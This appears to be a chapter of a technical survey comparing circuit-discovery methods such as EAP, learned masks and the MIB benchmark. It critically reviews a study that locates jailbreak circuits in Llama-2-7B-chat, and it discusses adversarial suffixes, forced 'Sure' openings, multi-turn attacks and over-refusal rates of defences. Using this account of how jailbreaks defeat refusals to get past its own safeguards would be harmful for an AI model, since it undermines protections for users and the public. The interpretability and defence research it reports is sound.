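Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC, head importance scoring and subnetwork probing, each at many settings. For each circuit they found, they computed the share of the known circuit's edges it contained and the share of all other edges it wrongly included. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. They drew the curve pessimistically between measured points, which may be why some areas fall well below 0.5.

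These are the areas when ablated units took their values from another prompt:

| Task | What the search optimized | ACDC | Head importance | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| | Task score | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 |
| Python documentation | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |
| | Task score | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 |
| Later year | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
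| | Task score | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.812 |
| Compiled: share of "x" | Task score | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.525 |
| Compiled: reversing a list | Task score | 0.200 | 0.577 | 0.193 |

With KL divergence, ACDC beats subnetwork probing by about 0.05 on each of the three language tasks. With the task scores, each method comes first on one of those tasks. Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC also did best at reversing a list, but in their table head importance scores have the highest value for that task.

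The comparison disadvantages subnetwork probing, because its masks covered components while the scoring counted edges. When Conmy and colleagues scored components instead, ACDC still scored higher with KL divergence, but subnetwork probing scored slightly higher with the task scores on all three language tasks (on Python documentation, for example, it scored 0.941 and ACDC 0.938). They call the overall results mixed.

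These results depend on the replacement values. With zeros and KL divergence, ACDC's area under the curve on the John-and-Mary task fell from 0.869 to 0.539, while the area for head importance scores hardly changed and the area for subnetwork probing fell the most. The Llama-2 jailbreak study also combined a learned mask with KL divergence and zeros, which is a reason to repeat its search with other replacement values.

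The reference circuits aren't fully reliable either, so a search that finds a better circuit than the human one can score worse for differing from it. For Python documentation, earlier researchers had picked out eight heads. The circuit with all 464 edges between those heads had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the full model. ACDC found a circuit with 258 edges and a divergence of 0.33.

None of the three methods reliably finds components that work against the behaviour. On the John-and-Mary task, one ACDC run kept nine heads, all among the 26 that people had identified, but missed the heads that lower the correct name's score. Conmy and colleagues attribute this to relying on a single measure, which does little to favour keeping a component that harms performance.

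### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the idea behind head importance scores to edges. Let $L$ be the model's score on a prompt, $e$ an edge's value on that prompt and $e'$ its value on the replacement prompt. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates the score after ablating the edge:

$$L(e')\approx L(e)+(e'-e)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

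Edge attribution patching (EAP) measures each edge's importance as the absolute value of the last term, averages this over the prompts, and keeps the top $k$ edges.

For each pair of prompts, this takes two forward passes to record the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients. Each component's input is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so all the edges into one input share that input's gradient. For Llama-2-7B, the program stores one activation difference for each of the 1,057 sources and one gradient for each of the 3,105 inputs, then multiplies the matching pairs to score all 1.6 million edges.

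EAP can't use KL divergence as its metric. The divergence between the full model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so every gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero. Researchers have to choose another metric, which for jailbreaks means deciding which refusal token to compare with "Sure". A learned mask can use KL divergence because it trains with many edges already off, so the divergence is above zero.

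EAP recovered the known circuit better than ACDC on two of the three language tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence was better on the third. Syed and colleagues conclude that EAP outperforms all earlier methods. The argument that it outperforms subnetwork probing is indirect, because it relies on ACDC having beaten subnetwork probing in the comparison above and EAP having done at least about as well as ACDC. The earlier comparison used masks over components, so it is weak evidence about masks over edges. Miller and colleagues later adapted both subnetwork probing and head importance scores to edges.

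EAP works well even though its estimates are inaccurate. On the Python task, Syed and colleagues found a weak correlation between its scores and the true effects of ablating each edge, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, and the fitted line suggested that EAP overstates effects about twofold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* explains that a method only has to rank the edges well to recover a circuit, and their exact scores matter less. Syed and colleagues recommend running ACDC on the edges that EAP keeps, which gave better results than EAP alone. This avoids most of ACDC's computation, but ACDC can't restore an edge that EAP has wrongly discarded.

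### When a gradient misleads

EAP uses a gradient, which describes a tiny change, but ablation can change an edge's value a great deal. Suppose a jailbroken model prefers "Sure" to a refusal by 4 logits, and one edge contributes 6 logits to that preference. If these are the only two options, "Sure" has a probability of 98%. Ablating the edge lowers the preference to −2 logits and the probability to 12%, a fall of 86 percentage points. EAP would estimate a fall of only 11 points, because the probability curve is nearly flat at 98%. Using the logit difference as the score removes this particular error.

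Switching to logits doesn't help with flat regions inside the model. An attention head that puts almost all its weight on one token barely responds to small changes in its query or key, whatever output metric the researcher uses. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists this among the known failures of gradient estimates, along with cancellation, where a component pushes the output one way directly and the other way through a later component. The gradient adds the two effects, so the component can get a score near zero even when both are large.

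EAP also makes errors when edges interact, because it scores each edge as if all the others stayed on. In the earlier example of two redundant heads, a later layer computes $\min(1,a+b)$ and both heads output 1. The sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change in either head doesn't affect the result. EAP therefore scores both heads zero and drops them, leaving a circuit that can't produce "Sure". A learned mask keeps one of them.

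EAP-IG, the version with integrated gradients, deals with flat regions by measuring the gradient at several points. In one of the two variants that *MIB* tests, the researcher blends the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. If $E$ and $E'$ are the embeddings of the original and replacement prompts, and $x_v$ is the input that an edge from $u$ feeds, the score is

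$$(a_u'-a_u)^{\top}\,\frac1Z\sum_{k=1}^{Z}\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\right|_{E'+\frac kZ(E-E')}$$

Here $a_u$ and $a_u'$ are the source's outputs on the two prompts. *MIB* uses five steps ($Z=5$). The other variant blends the activations of each layer separately, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

For the two redundant heads, suppose that both outputs are 0 on a refused request and rise evenly along the blend. At the five steps their sum is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two steps and 0 at the other three, so each head gets a score of magnitude 0.4 and the researcher sees both. A defender who wants to find every route to "Sure" would do better here with EAP-IG than with a learned mask, which hides one of the heads. But EAP-IG can still miss a backup head that becomes active only when the main one is ablated, because its scoring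 involves no ablation.

EAP-IG requires a replacement prompt of the same length because it blends each embedding with its counterpart in the other prompt. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that such matched prompts are easy to write for templated tasks and much harder for natural behaviours. For adversarial suffixes, a failed suffix from the same GCG search would work. Relevance patching, a newer method described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer, and needs only one backward pass.

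### Edge Pruning against EAP and ACDC

Edge Pruning provides the best evidence that learned masks can beat gradient scores. Bhaskar and colleagues compared it with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 Small, testing each method on new prompts. The methods performed similarly for large circuits on the John-and-Mary task with a single sentence template and on a task about choosing "he" or "she", but Edge Pruning did better for small circuits. It did much better on the later-year task and on a John-and-Mary task with 30 templates. On the 30-template task, its circuit had 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's and matched the model just as well.

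Varied templates are closer to jailbreak prompts than a single template is, so this result is encouraging for learned masks. Edge Pruning could also handle far more data. With 100,000 John-and-Mary examples, ACDC improved but took prohibitively long, and EAP was fast but produced worse circuits. The jailbreak study had only 100 training prompts, so it couldn't have gained much from Edge Pruning's ability to handle more data.

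The comparison somewhat favors Edge Pruning because it trains on KL divergence, which was also the main test, whereas EAP can't use it. Edge Pruning also had the highest task scores on all four tasks, but a circuit with a higher logit difference doesn't necessarily match the full model better. The test on the two compiled models avoids both problems because the correct edges are known. Edge Pruning recovered those circuits perfectly, but the models are tiny.

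Bhaskar and colleagues did not compare Edge Pruning with other mask methods, saying that Conmy and colleagues had found those methods much worse than ACDC. In that study, however, subnetwork probing with KL divergence trailed ACDC by about 0.05, and the masks were over components rather than edges. It is therefore still unknown whether Edge Pruning finds better circuits than subnetwork probing with edge masks. A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that mask methods usually find smaller circuits than the alternatives.

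### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* compares search methods on four tasks: John and Mary, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. If $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the replacement prompt's answer, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ is

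$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. *MIB* then combines the sizes in two ways. Circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average of $|1-f|$ over all sizes, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of $f$ itself and rewards circuits that do the task strongly, even more strongly than the full model.

The benchmark's only mask method for circuits is Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS). Like subnetwork probing, it trains a random mask with KL divergence and a size penalty, but it draws its mask values from a different distribution. *MIB* doesn't include subnetwork probing or Edge Pruning. It also has a small transformer that its developers trained to contain a known circuit for the John-and-Mary task, on which they report an AUC. These are the results for the cases in which UGS ran:

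| Method | Known circuit (AUC) | John and Mary, GPT-2 (CMD) | John and Mary, Qwen (CMD) | Multiple choice, Qwen (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact ablation of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| UGS (learned mask) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

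EAP-IG with blended inputs was best on average across the benchmark, while UGS was competitive on CMD but weaker on CPR. Relative to the gradient methods, UGS did worst on the multiple-choice questions. That task has 110 training prompts, compared with 10,000 for the John and Mary task, so UGS may have had too little data to train its mask. A jailbreak study with 100 prompts would have the same problem. However, this is one result on one model, and UGS was slightly ahead of EAP-IG by CPR on this task.

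The exact method measures the true effect of ablating each edge separately, but it scored worse than its approximations on Qwen and below chance on the known circuit. *MIB* suggests that the method may have been run on too few examples because it is so slow. It also notes that even a perfect measurement of each edge alone may not predict the effect of ablating many together. That should favour learned masks, but UGS, which learns one, didn't come first either.

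CMD is a poor measure of how well a method finds small circuits. It weights every percentage point of circuit size equally, so circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges make up half of the total, and circuits with less than 5% make up a twentieth. A method whose circuits failed completely at sizes up to 3% of the edges and were perfect above that would get a CMD of about 0.03, the same as most methods in the GPT-2 column. The jailbreak circuits have 5% of the edges or fewer, and Edge Pruning had its advantage on small circuits.

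*MIB* has no results for a learned edge mask on Gemma-2 2B or Llama-3.1 8B because UGS didn't fit on an 80 GB GPU for these larger models, even with one prompt at a time.

Later entries combined the two approaches. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used *MIB*. One team started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores and tested it on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 and Qwen and on multiple choice in Qwen. Its CMD was almost the same as that of EAP-IG alone. Both methods scored 0.03 in GPT-2 and 0.02 in Qwen on John and Mary, and the multiple-choice CMD fell from 0.08 to 0.07. On John and Mary, CPR rose from 1.85 to 2.37 in GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.71 in Qwen, but it didn't change on multiple choice. Averaging the combined method's scores with those from three kinds of EAP lowered the multiple-choice CMD to 0.04.

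Another team used EAP-IG but recomputed the scores on resampled prompts and dropped edges whose scores changed sign. This gave some of the best CMD results, although it did worse than ordinary EAP-IG on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14. Arad and colleagues think that removing the inconsistent edges keeps the circuit closer to the full model. Jailbreak researchers could adopt the technique with little effort, since their prompts vary so much.

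### When a mask matches the model for the wrong reason

Subnetwork probing trains a mask to optimize the same score that researchers then use to judge it. A low KL divergence therefore shows that the optimization worked, but it is only indirect evidence that the mask has found what the model uses. One sign of this problem is that subnetwork probing can fit a scrambled network.

Subnetwork probing can also miss edges whose effects cancel. Suppose that three edges add 5, 2 and −2 to the model's preference for "Sure", which totals 5. A circuit with only the first edge also gives 5 and has a lower size penalty, so training will favour it over the true set of three. The mask then drops one edge that supports the jailbreak and one that still pushes towards refusal. Testing on new prompts won't reveal the mistake if the two edges cancel on those prompts too.

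EAP would score these edges at 5, 2 and 2 and rank all three above edges with no effect. It keeps the sign of each effect until the last step, so a researcher can find heads that resist a jailbreak by looking for negative scores. For the same reason, a circuit made from EAP's top edges may need more edges to reach the same KL divergence. A learned mask's smaller circuit is better as a compact set of sufficient edges, but it doesn't necessarily describe the model better.

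### Choosing a method

For a model of Llama-2's size, EAP or EAP-IG is a sensible starting point if the researcher has matched prompts. Either method takes minutes rather than days, so the researcher can repeat it on different samples of prompts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, describes the common practice of ranking edges by such scores and then confirming the top ones with real ablations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers have extended EAP-IG to single prompts, which would help show whether different jailbreaks share a circuit.

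Subnetwork probing is worth using when the researcher wants to know whether a small set of edges is enough to produce the behaviour. It tests edges together, works with KL divergence, and can use the same ablation that the researcher will apply later. Starting the mask from EAP-IG's scores should shorten training, and unlike keeping only the top-scoring edges, it means training can still restore low-ranked ones.

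Without matched prompts, researchers can use zeros with either approach, but replacing everything with zeros is a large change, and gradient estimates tend to be inaccurate for large changes. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes a mask method called IBCircuit that needs no contrasting prompts. ACDC remains useful for small models and for trimming a circuit that a faster method has found.

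The costs below are for 100 prompts on Llama-2-7B, except where the table says otherwise:

| Method | Cost | Units | Inputs needed | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | About 159 million forward passes | Edges | Replacement values, a threshold | Far too slow for large models; depends on the order of tests; keeps one of two redundant edges |
| Head importance scores | 200 forward and 100 backward passes | Components | Replacement values, a score other than KL divergence | Can't separate a component's edges; misses redundant components |
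| EAP | 200 forward and 100 backward passes | Edges | Replacement values, a score other than KL divergence | Inaccurate for large changes; misses redundant edges; ignores interactions |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs, five steps | About 700 forward and 500 backward passes | Edges | Replacement prompts of equal length, a task score | Misses backups that only ablation activates; uses blended inputs that never occur in practice |
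| Subnetwork probing | About 2,000 forward and backward passes per mask, at AutoCircuit's defaults | Weights, neurons, components or edges | Replacement values (zeros will do), a penalty strength | Keeps one of two redundant edges; drops edges that cancel; varies with the seed; can fit a scrambled network |
| Edge Pruning | 6,000 training steps on 32 GPUs for CodeLlama-13B | Edges and components | Matched replacement prompts, a target size | Heavy use of memory; otherwise similar to subnetwork probing |

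## A full case: jailbreak prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat

Mehrbod and colleagues presented their study of Llama-2-7B-chat at a 2025 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference, and posted it as a preprint in August 2026. They report that subnetwork probing finds faithful circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges, while EAP doesn't. They also report that the most important components respond to the system prompt, the request and the suffix together. When they ablated a circuit while the model chose its first token, the model often went back to refusing.

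### Faithfulness below 10% of the edges

EAP ranked the edges by how much removing each one would change the cross-entropy loss, which for a one-token target is $-\log p(\text{Sure})$. The learned mask was trained to minimize the KL divergence from the full model. Both methods set ablated edges to zero. When the circuits kept fewer than 10% of the edges, EAP's had a high loss on the test prompts and the mask's had a low one.

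Readers can't compare the two curves directly, because the plot for EAP shows cross-entropy and the plot for subnetwork probing shows KL divergence. (Mehrbod and colleagues write that they evaluated both methods on both measures, but they plot only one for each.) The two can rank circuits differently. Suppose the full model gives "Sure" a probability of 60% and "I", the start of a refusal, 40%:

| Circuit | "Sure" | "I" | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
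|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of the model | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Nearly always "Sure" | 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 1.18 |

The second circuit scores better on cross-entropy, even though it matches the full model badly. If the full model is almost certain of "Sure" on every prompt, the two measures are nearly the same and the mismatch hardly matters. Mehrbod and colleagues don't report how certain the model was.

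The task was also harder for EAP. The mask was trained on the same measure that its plot shows, with edges zeroed in the same way, while EAP had to estimate the effect of zeroing an edge from a gradient, which is unreliable for such a large change. Cross-entropy may also skew EAP's ranking toward edges that matter for weak attacks. The size of its gradient with respect to the logit of "Sure" is $1-p(\text{Sure})$, which is 0.01 when the model gives "Sure" a probability of 99% and 0.5 when the probability is 50%. In an average over prompts, a suffix that barely works can therefore count about fifty times as much as one that works very well.

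A learned mask may well do better at small sizes anyway, as Edge Pruning did on GPT-2 Small. But the study doesn't show by how much, or whether EAP would have matched it using a logit difference as its score.

### What the important components respond to

Mehrbod and colleagues drew one circuit for each dataset. They ranked its components by the sum of the absolute scores of their edges, and labelled the top components with the two tokens that produced the largest activations there. These tokens came from the system prompt, the request and the suffix. They take this mix as support for Wei and colleagues' competing-objectives hypothesis, with the model balancing its safety constraints against the jailbreak's instructions.

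This is weak support. The prompts contain little besides a system prompt, a request and a suffix, so almost any label would come from one of these parts. The spread of labels would be stronger evidence if randomly chosen components had a different spread, or if it changed when the model refused, but the study includes neither comparison. Each component also has only two labels, so none can show all three parts of the prompt.

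A large activation at a token also doesn't show that the head attends to that token. A head's output at any position mixes information from earlier positions, so a large output at a word in the suffix could consist mostly of information about the request. The ranking adds up learned mask scores, which reflect how firmly training kept each edge rather than how much the edge affects the model's output. It therefore favours components with many edges over a component with one crucial edge.

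Even a component that combined all three parts wouldn't be evidence of a conflict between objectives, because language models also combine information from the whole prompt when they answer harmless questions. Evidence of a conflict would be one set of components that pushes towards refusal and another that pushes towards compliance on the same prompt. A mask trained on KL divergence tends to drop the components whose effect is outweighed, so this search was poorly suited to finding them.

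Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the last tokens before the answer. When a suffix succeeded, it contributed the most and the harmful request contributed almost nothing. This is hard to reconcile with a model that weighs the request against the suffix. It doesn't refute that reading of the Llama-2 diagrams, though, because the study used a different measure and was done mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a newer model.

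The diagrams also show much smaller circuits than the ones ablated in the refusal experiments. They contain 0.05% of the edges (about 800), while the ablated circuits contain 5% (about 80,000). Removing the larger circuits brought refusals back, but Mehrbod and colleagues don't report ablating the smaller ones, so nobody knows how many refusals would return after removing only those edges.

### Refusals after ablating the circuit

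To test whether the circuit is necessary, Mehrbod and colleagues set the circuit's edges to zero while the model generated the first token of its answer to the jailbreak prompt. The full model then generated the rest. For comparison, they put a random token in the first position and had the full model continue from there.

These are the shares of answers that were refusals, with 95% confidence intervals calculated for 50 test prompts:

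| Source of the first token | Hacking and stealing | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 0.28 (0.17–0.42) | 0.30 (0.19–0.44) |
| Model without the circuit for one target token | 0.36 (0.24–0.50) | 0.54 (0.40–0.67) |
| Model without the circuit for three target tokens | 0.48 (0.35–0.61) | 0.80 (0.67–0.89) |

The best result, 0.80 against 0.30, is far too large to be an accident of which prompts were in the test set. Treating the two rows as independent samples, the difference of 50 percentage points has an interval of about 31 to 64. The others are less secure. On the hacking dataset, the three-token circuit beats the random token by 20 points, with an interval from about 1 to 37. The one-token circuit beats it by 8 points, with an interval from about −10 to 25, so it may do no better than a random token. (Both rows use the same prompts, so a comparison prompt by prompt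 might give narrower intervals, but the paper has only the totals.)

These intervals account only for variation in the choice of test prompts. A mask trained with another seed or on another 100 prompts would contain different edges, and its refusal rate could fall outside the intervals.

The hacking dataset gives the worse results, which is odd because its requests are near-paraphrases of one another. The suffixes may matter more than the requests, or the model may have several ways of producing "Sure" on these prompts and the mask may have kept only one. Mehrbod and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

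In the abstract, they write that ablation can reduce attack success rates "by up to 80%". The only 80% in their results is the refusal rate of 0.80. That would mean the attack success rate fell by 80 points only if the full model complied with every test prompt and every answer that wasn't a refusal counts as a successful attack. They don't report how often the full model refused these prompts.

The jailbreak prompts may not have made Llama-2-7B-chat comply every time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) ran standard GCG on this model and got harmful answers to 65.6% of the requests in one collection and 36.5% in another. Mehrbod and colleagues used an improved version of the attack and may have kept only the suffixes that worked, so compliance could have started close to 100%. If it started at 65.6%, it would have fallen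 by about 46 points. Compared with the random token, the only baseline in the table, refusals rose by 8 to 50 points.

### Why the first token matters so much

Changing one token can switch a whole answer between refusal and compliance because safety training mostly affects how answers begin. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also tested the base model, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who apologize for not doing something rarely go on to do it.

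Safety training can therefore succeed by changing very little. Write $x$ for the request and $h$ for a harmful answer whose first token is $h_1$. The probability of the answer is

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\;p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

where $h_{>1}$ is everything after the first token. If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor hasn't changed and the model would carry on happily once someone got it past the first token.

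Qi and colleagues checked whether this had happened by comparing the chat model with the base model at each token of a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two models was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. They attribute this to how developers train the models. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once those begin with refusals, there are almost no harmful openings to penalize.

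As expected, the chat model gave more harmful answers when it was forced to begin with the opening of one. The rate was 42.1% with five tokens supplied and 57.0% with 40. When the model was forced to begin with a refusal, none of its answers were harmful.

In the Llama-2 circuit study, the ablation can influence the final answer only through the one token that it supplies. The refusal rate on a prompt $x$ is therefore

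$$P(\text{refusal}\mid x)=\sum_t p_{\text{ablated}}(t\mid x)\;P_{\text{full}}(\text{refusal}\mid x,t)$$

where $t$ runs over the possible first tokens. Everything in the second factor belongs to the unaltered model. As a rough illustration, suppose that the full model always refuses after "I" and refuses 30% of the time after anything else, as it did after random tokens. To reach a refusal rate of 0.80, the ablated model would have to start with "I" on about 71% of the prompts. The result of 0.36 on the hacking dataset would take only about 9%.

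This suggests a baseline that the study lacks, which is to make every answer start with "I". That requires no circuit, and Qi and colleagues' results suggest that it might restore many refusals. If it matched the ablation's 0.80, the ablation would be a needlessly complicated way to choose the first word. The ablation might still be more selective, choosing "I" after a jailbreak but leaving "Sure" in place after a harmless request.

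The suffix is also still in the prompt when the full model takes over, which may be why some attacks still worked. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes do more than produce an affirmative opening. When they forced that opening but blocked attention from the suffix to the last tokens of the prompt, most attacks failed. Mehrbod and colleagues searched only for the edges that affect the first one to three tokens of the answer, so their circuit could miss whatever the suffix does to the rest of it.

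### A jailbreak circuit or general damage

The table is consistent with the claim that Llama-2 uses this circuit to get from the suffix to "Sure". It is also consistent with a less interesting explanation, that zeroing 80,000 edges damages the model, so the suffix stops working and the model gives its usual response to a harmful request.

The ablated model showed clear signs of damage. When Mehrbod and colleagues let it write whole answers, it produced nonsense. Of the six examples they print, five begin as refusals and then become incoherent, as in "I cannot assistants: I cannot assistants", and the sixth repeats "Sure". They also report that without the circuit, the model often repeated tokens from the start of its answer and almost always ended up producing the same output. If that output was usually "I cannot", the ablated model may have been ignoring the prompt.

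The answer "Sure" came from a prompt whose suffix contains the letters "Sure". This fits the suspicion that some suffixes work partly by giving the model a word to copy, through edges that the mask missed. But this is only one example, and another suffix containing "surely" led to a refusal.

However, the ablated model's openings were mostly recognizable refusals rather than random words. In the random-token baseline, an arbitrary change to the first token restored far fewer refusals, at least on the general dataset. Something in the remaining 95% of the edges still linked these prompts to refusal.

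But a damaged chat model could do that even if the circuit weren't special. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, while studying attacks that force an answer to begin with "Sure, here is". Replacing the model's activation at the start of the answer with the average from harmful prompts brought refusals back to 100%. The average from harmless prompts also did so, at every layer, so the first result wasn't evidence about how the model represents harm. Replacing the activation with almost any other broke the attack, and the model went back to refusing.

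Kwon also tested where the refusals come from. Blocking attention from the early part of the answer to the forced opening raised refusals in the chat model from 3% to 24%. In the base version of the same model, which has no safety training, blocking the same attention reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, and the answers just got worse. So the forced opening influenced both models to a similar degree, and the chat model refused once that influence weakened. These attacks differ from suffixes, and the models are smaller than Llama-2, but the same thing could easily happen when someone zeroes the edges that produce "Sure".

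A random token in the first position doesn't control for this kind of damage, because the full model still generates the rest of the response. The experiment also needed a control that zeroed a random 5% of the edges, repeated with several random sets. When Kwon replaced a direction associated with harm with random vectors added to the model's activations, the random vectors restored refusals 14% of the time on average, but the rate for individual vectors ranged from 0% to 60%. A single random control could therefore hide a real effect or make a spurious one look large.

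Measuring how the refusal rate changes with the size of the ablated circuit would also help. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tried a far smaller intervention on the same model. They trained a replacement for each MLP layer that breaks the layer's output into 4,096 features, and traced how the features influence one another on harmless and jailbreak prompts. Four of their 30 attacks worked, and ablating the top three features stopped none of the four.

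They suggest that the attacks depend on distributed pathways, not individual features. But a method that worked half the time would still fail in all four attempts one time in 16. Their attacks were hand-written prompts, such as role-play, and one of the four that succeeded began "As a responsible and ethical AI language", so they may not all have been jailbreaks. Their result is compatible with the Llama-2 circuit result, since removing three features may be too little and removing 80,000 edges too much. Testing a range of removals between those extremes, and comparing each with removing the same number of random edges, would distinguish a distributed mechanism from damage that grows with the number of edges removed.

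Mehrbod and colleagues report ablations only for subnetwork probing. Ablating the circuits that EAP found would also be a useful comparison, because their poor faithfulness doesn't imply that they're unnecessary. If removing EAP's top 5% restored as many refusals, the result wouldn't depend on the learned mask.

### Detecting jailbreaks

The experiment measures how often a model refuses, although the title and one of the section headings refer to detecting jailbreaks. A detector has to separate jailbreak prompts from other prompts. One based on this procedure could run each prompt through both models and flag it when the full model starts with "Sure" and the ablated model starts with a refusal. This would take fairly little compute, because the ablated model only has to produce one token.

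Mehrbod and colleagues ran no harmless prompts, so the false-alarm rate of such a detector is unknown. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the model can still do other tasks. The model may use the same circuit to begin harmless answers with "Sure". If the model without the circuit gives the same output to almost every prompt, the detector could flag nearly all of them.

Even a modest false-alarm rate would be a problem. If 100 out of 100,000 requests are jailbreaks, a detector that catches 80% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests would raise 80 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 63 would be right.

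*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) does measure this, testing several defences for Google's Gemma-2-9B on harmless benchmarks. The unprotected model already refused 14.0% of the prompts in XSTest, a set that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. Asking the model to check its own answers raised this to 20.6%. Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier, did well on XSTest but flagged 13.2% of the exam questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. A circuit-based detector could also do well on one set of harmless prompts and badly on another, so testing it on a single set wouldn't be enough.

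The results also depend on how the researchers counted refusals, which the paper doesn't explain. If they searched for phrases like "I cannot", an answer that starts with an apology and then supplies the instructions would count as a refusal, and an answer that neither refuses nor helps would count as a failure to refuse. Qi and colleagues avoided both problems by having GPT-4 judge whether each answer was harmful.

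### How far the result carries to newer models

Llama-2 suited this study because its weights are public, its safety training is strict, and GCG jailbreaks it often enough to supply examples. But models and attacks have changed since its release in 2023, and nobody has published the same edge search on a current model.

Refusal still depends on early tokens in newer models. Zhang and colleagues forced models to begin their replies with the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and refusals on a standard set of harmful requests fell from about 100% to below 10%, including in gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted longer openings but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. According to *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), forced openings of 5 to 25 tokens succeeded 49.6% of the time on average across five models, including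 Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

The first token may not be the best target, however. In Kwon's experiments, restoring a signal of harm only at the start of the answer brought back 9% of refusals, while restoring it over the first half of a short answer brought back 42%. The forced words "Sure, here is" stayed in the text throughout, which makes them harder to overcome than a "Sure" that the model never writes. Still, a search that targets one token could miss much of what happens early in the answer. The improvement that Mehrbod and colleagues saw with three target tokens also suggests this. In a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the first token isn't the start of the answer, so researchers would have to choose another target.

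Adversarial suffixes have become less important. According to *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), safety training has made current models substantially robust to single-prompt attacks, including optimized suffixes. Attackers do better by spreading a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. Against such attacks, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers only 59.9% of the time on average across five benchmarks.

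Their defence uses the same sensitivity to early tokens. They train the model to begin each turn by assessing the user's intent and writing down a decision to comply or refuse, and then to answer accordingly. The version that rewards a correct decision raised the average to 90.4%. It also raised the share of XSTest prompts that the model wrongly refused from 10.0% to 20.4%, even though half of the training conversations were harmless. The search that found the Llama-2 circuits used no harmless prompts, so the circuits' effect on harmless prompts could be considerably worse.

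## Learned masks for backdoors, refusals and safety classifiers

Mehrbod and colleagues trained their masks to reproduce "Sure" and then ablated the circuits they found, so the training did nothing to protect the model's other abilities. Researchers can instead train a mask to find units whose removal eliminates one behaviour and preserves the rest. They have done this for memorized facts, planted triggers, refusals and the mistakes of safety classifiers. None of these searches used ordinary jailbreak prompts, but some included controls that the Llama-2 study lacks.

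### Suppressing one ability and keeping the others

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for the weights that GPT-2 needs for a chosen set of facts, such as that a cafe is a type of restaurant. If $G$ is the full model, $R$ the model that remains after the removal, and $U$ a distribution that gives every token the same probability, their loss is

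$$\lambda_1 D_{KL}(U\,\|\,R)_{\text{chosen facts}}+\lambda_2 D_{KL}(G\,\|\,R)_{\text{other facts}}+\lambda_3 D_{KL}(G\,\|\,R)_{\text{ordinary text}}+\lambda_4\,(\text{share removed})$$

The first term pushes the remaining model towards guessing on the chosen facts. The next two keep its behaviour close to the full model's on everything else, and the last keeps the removed set small.

They measured the result by perplexity, which is high when a model gives the right word a low probability. These are the changes in GPT-2 Small, averaged over seven sets of facts and three seeds:

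| What they removed | Chosen facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original perplexity) | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
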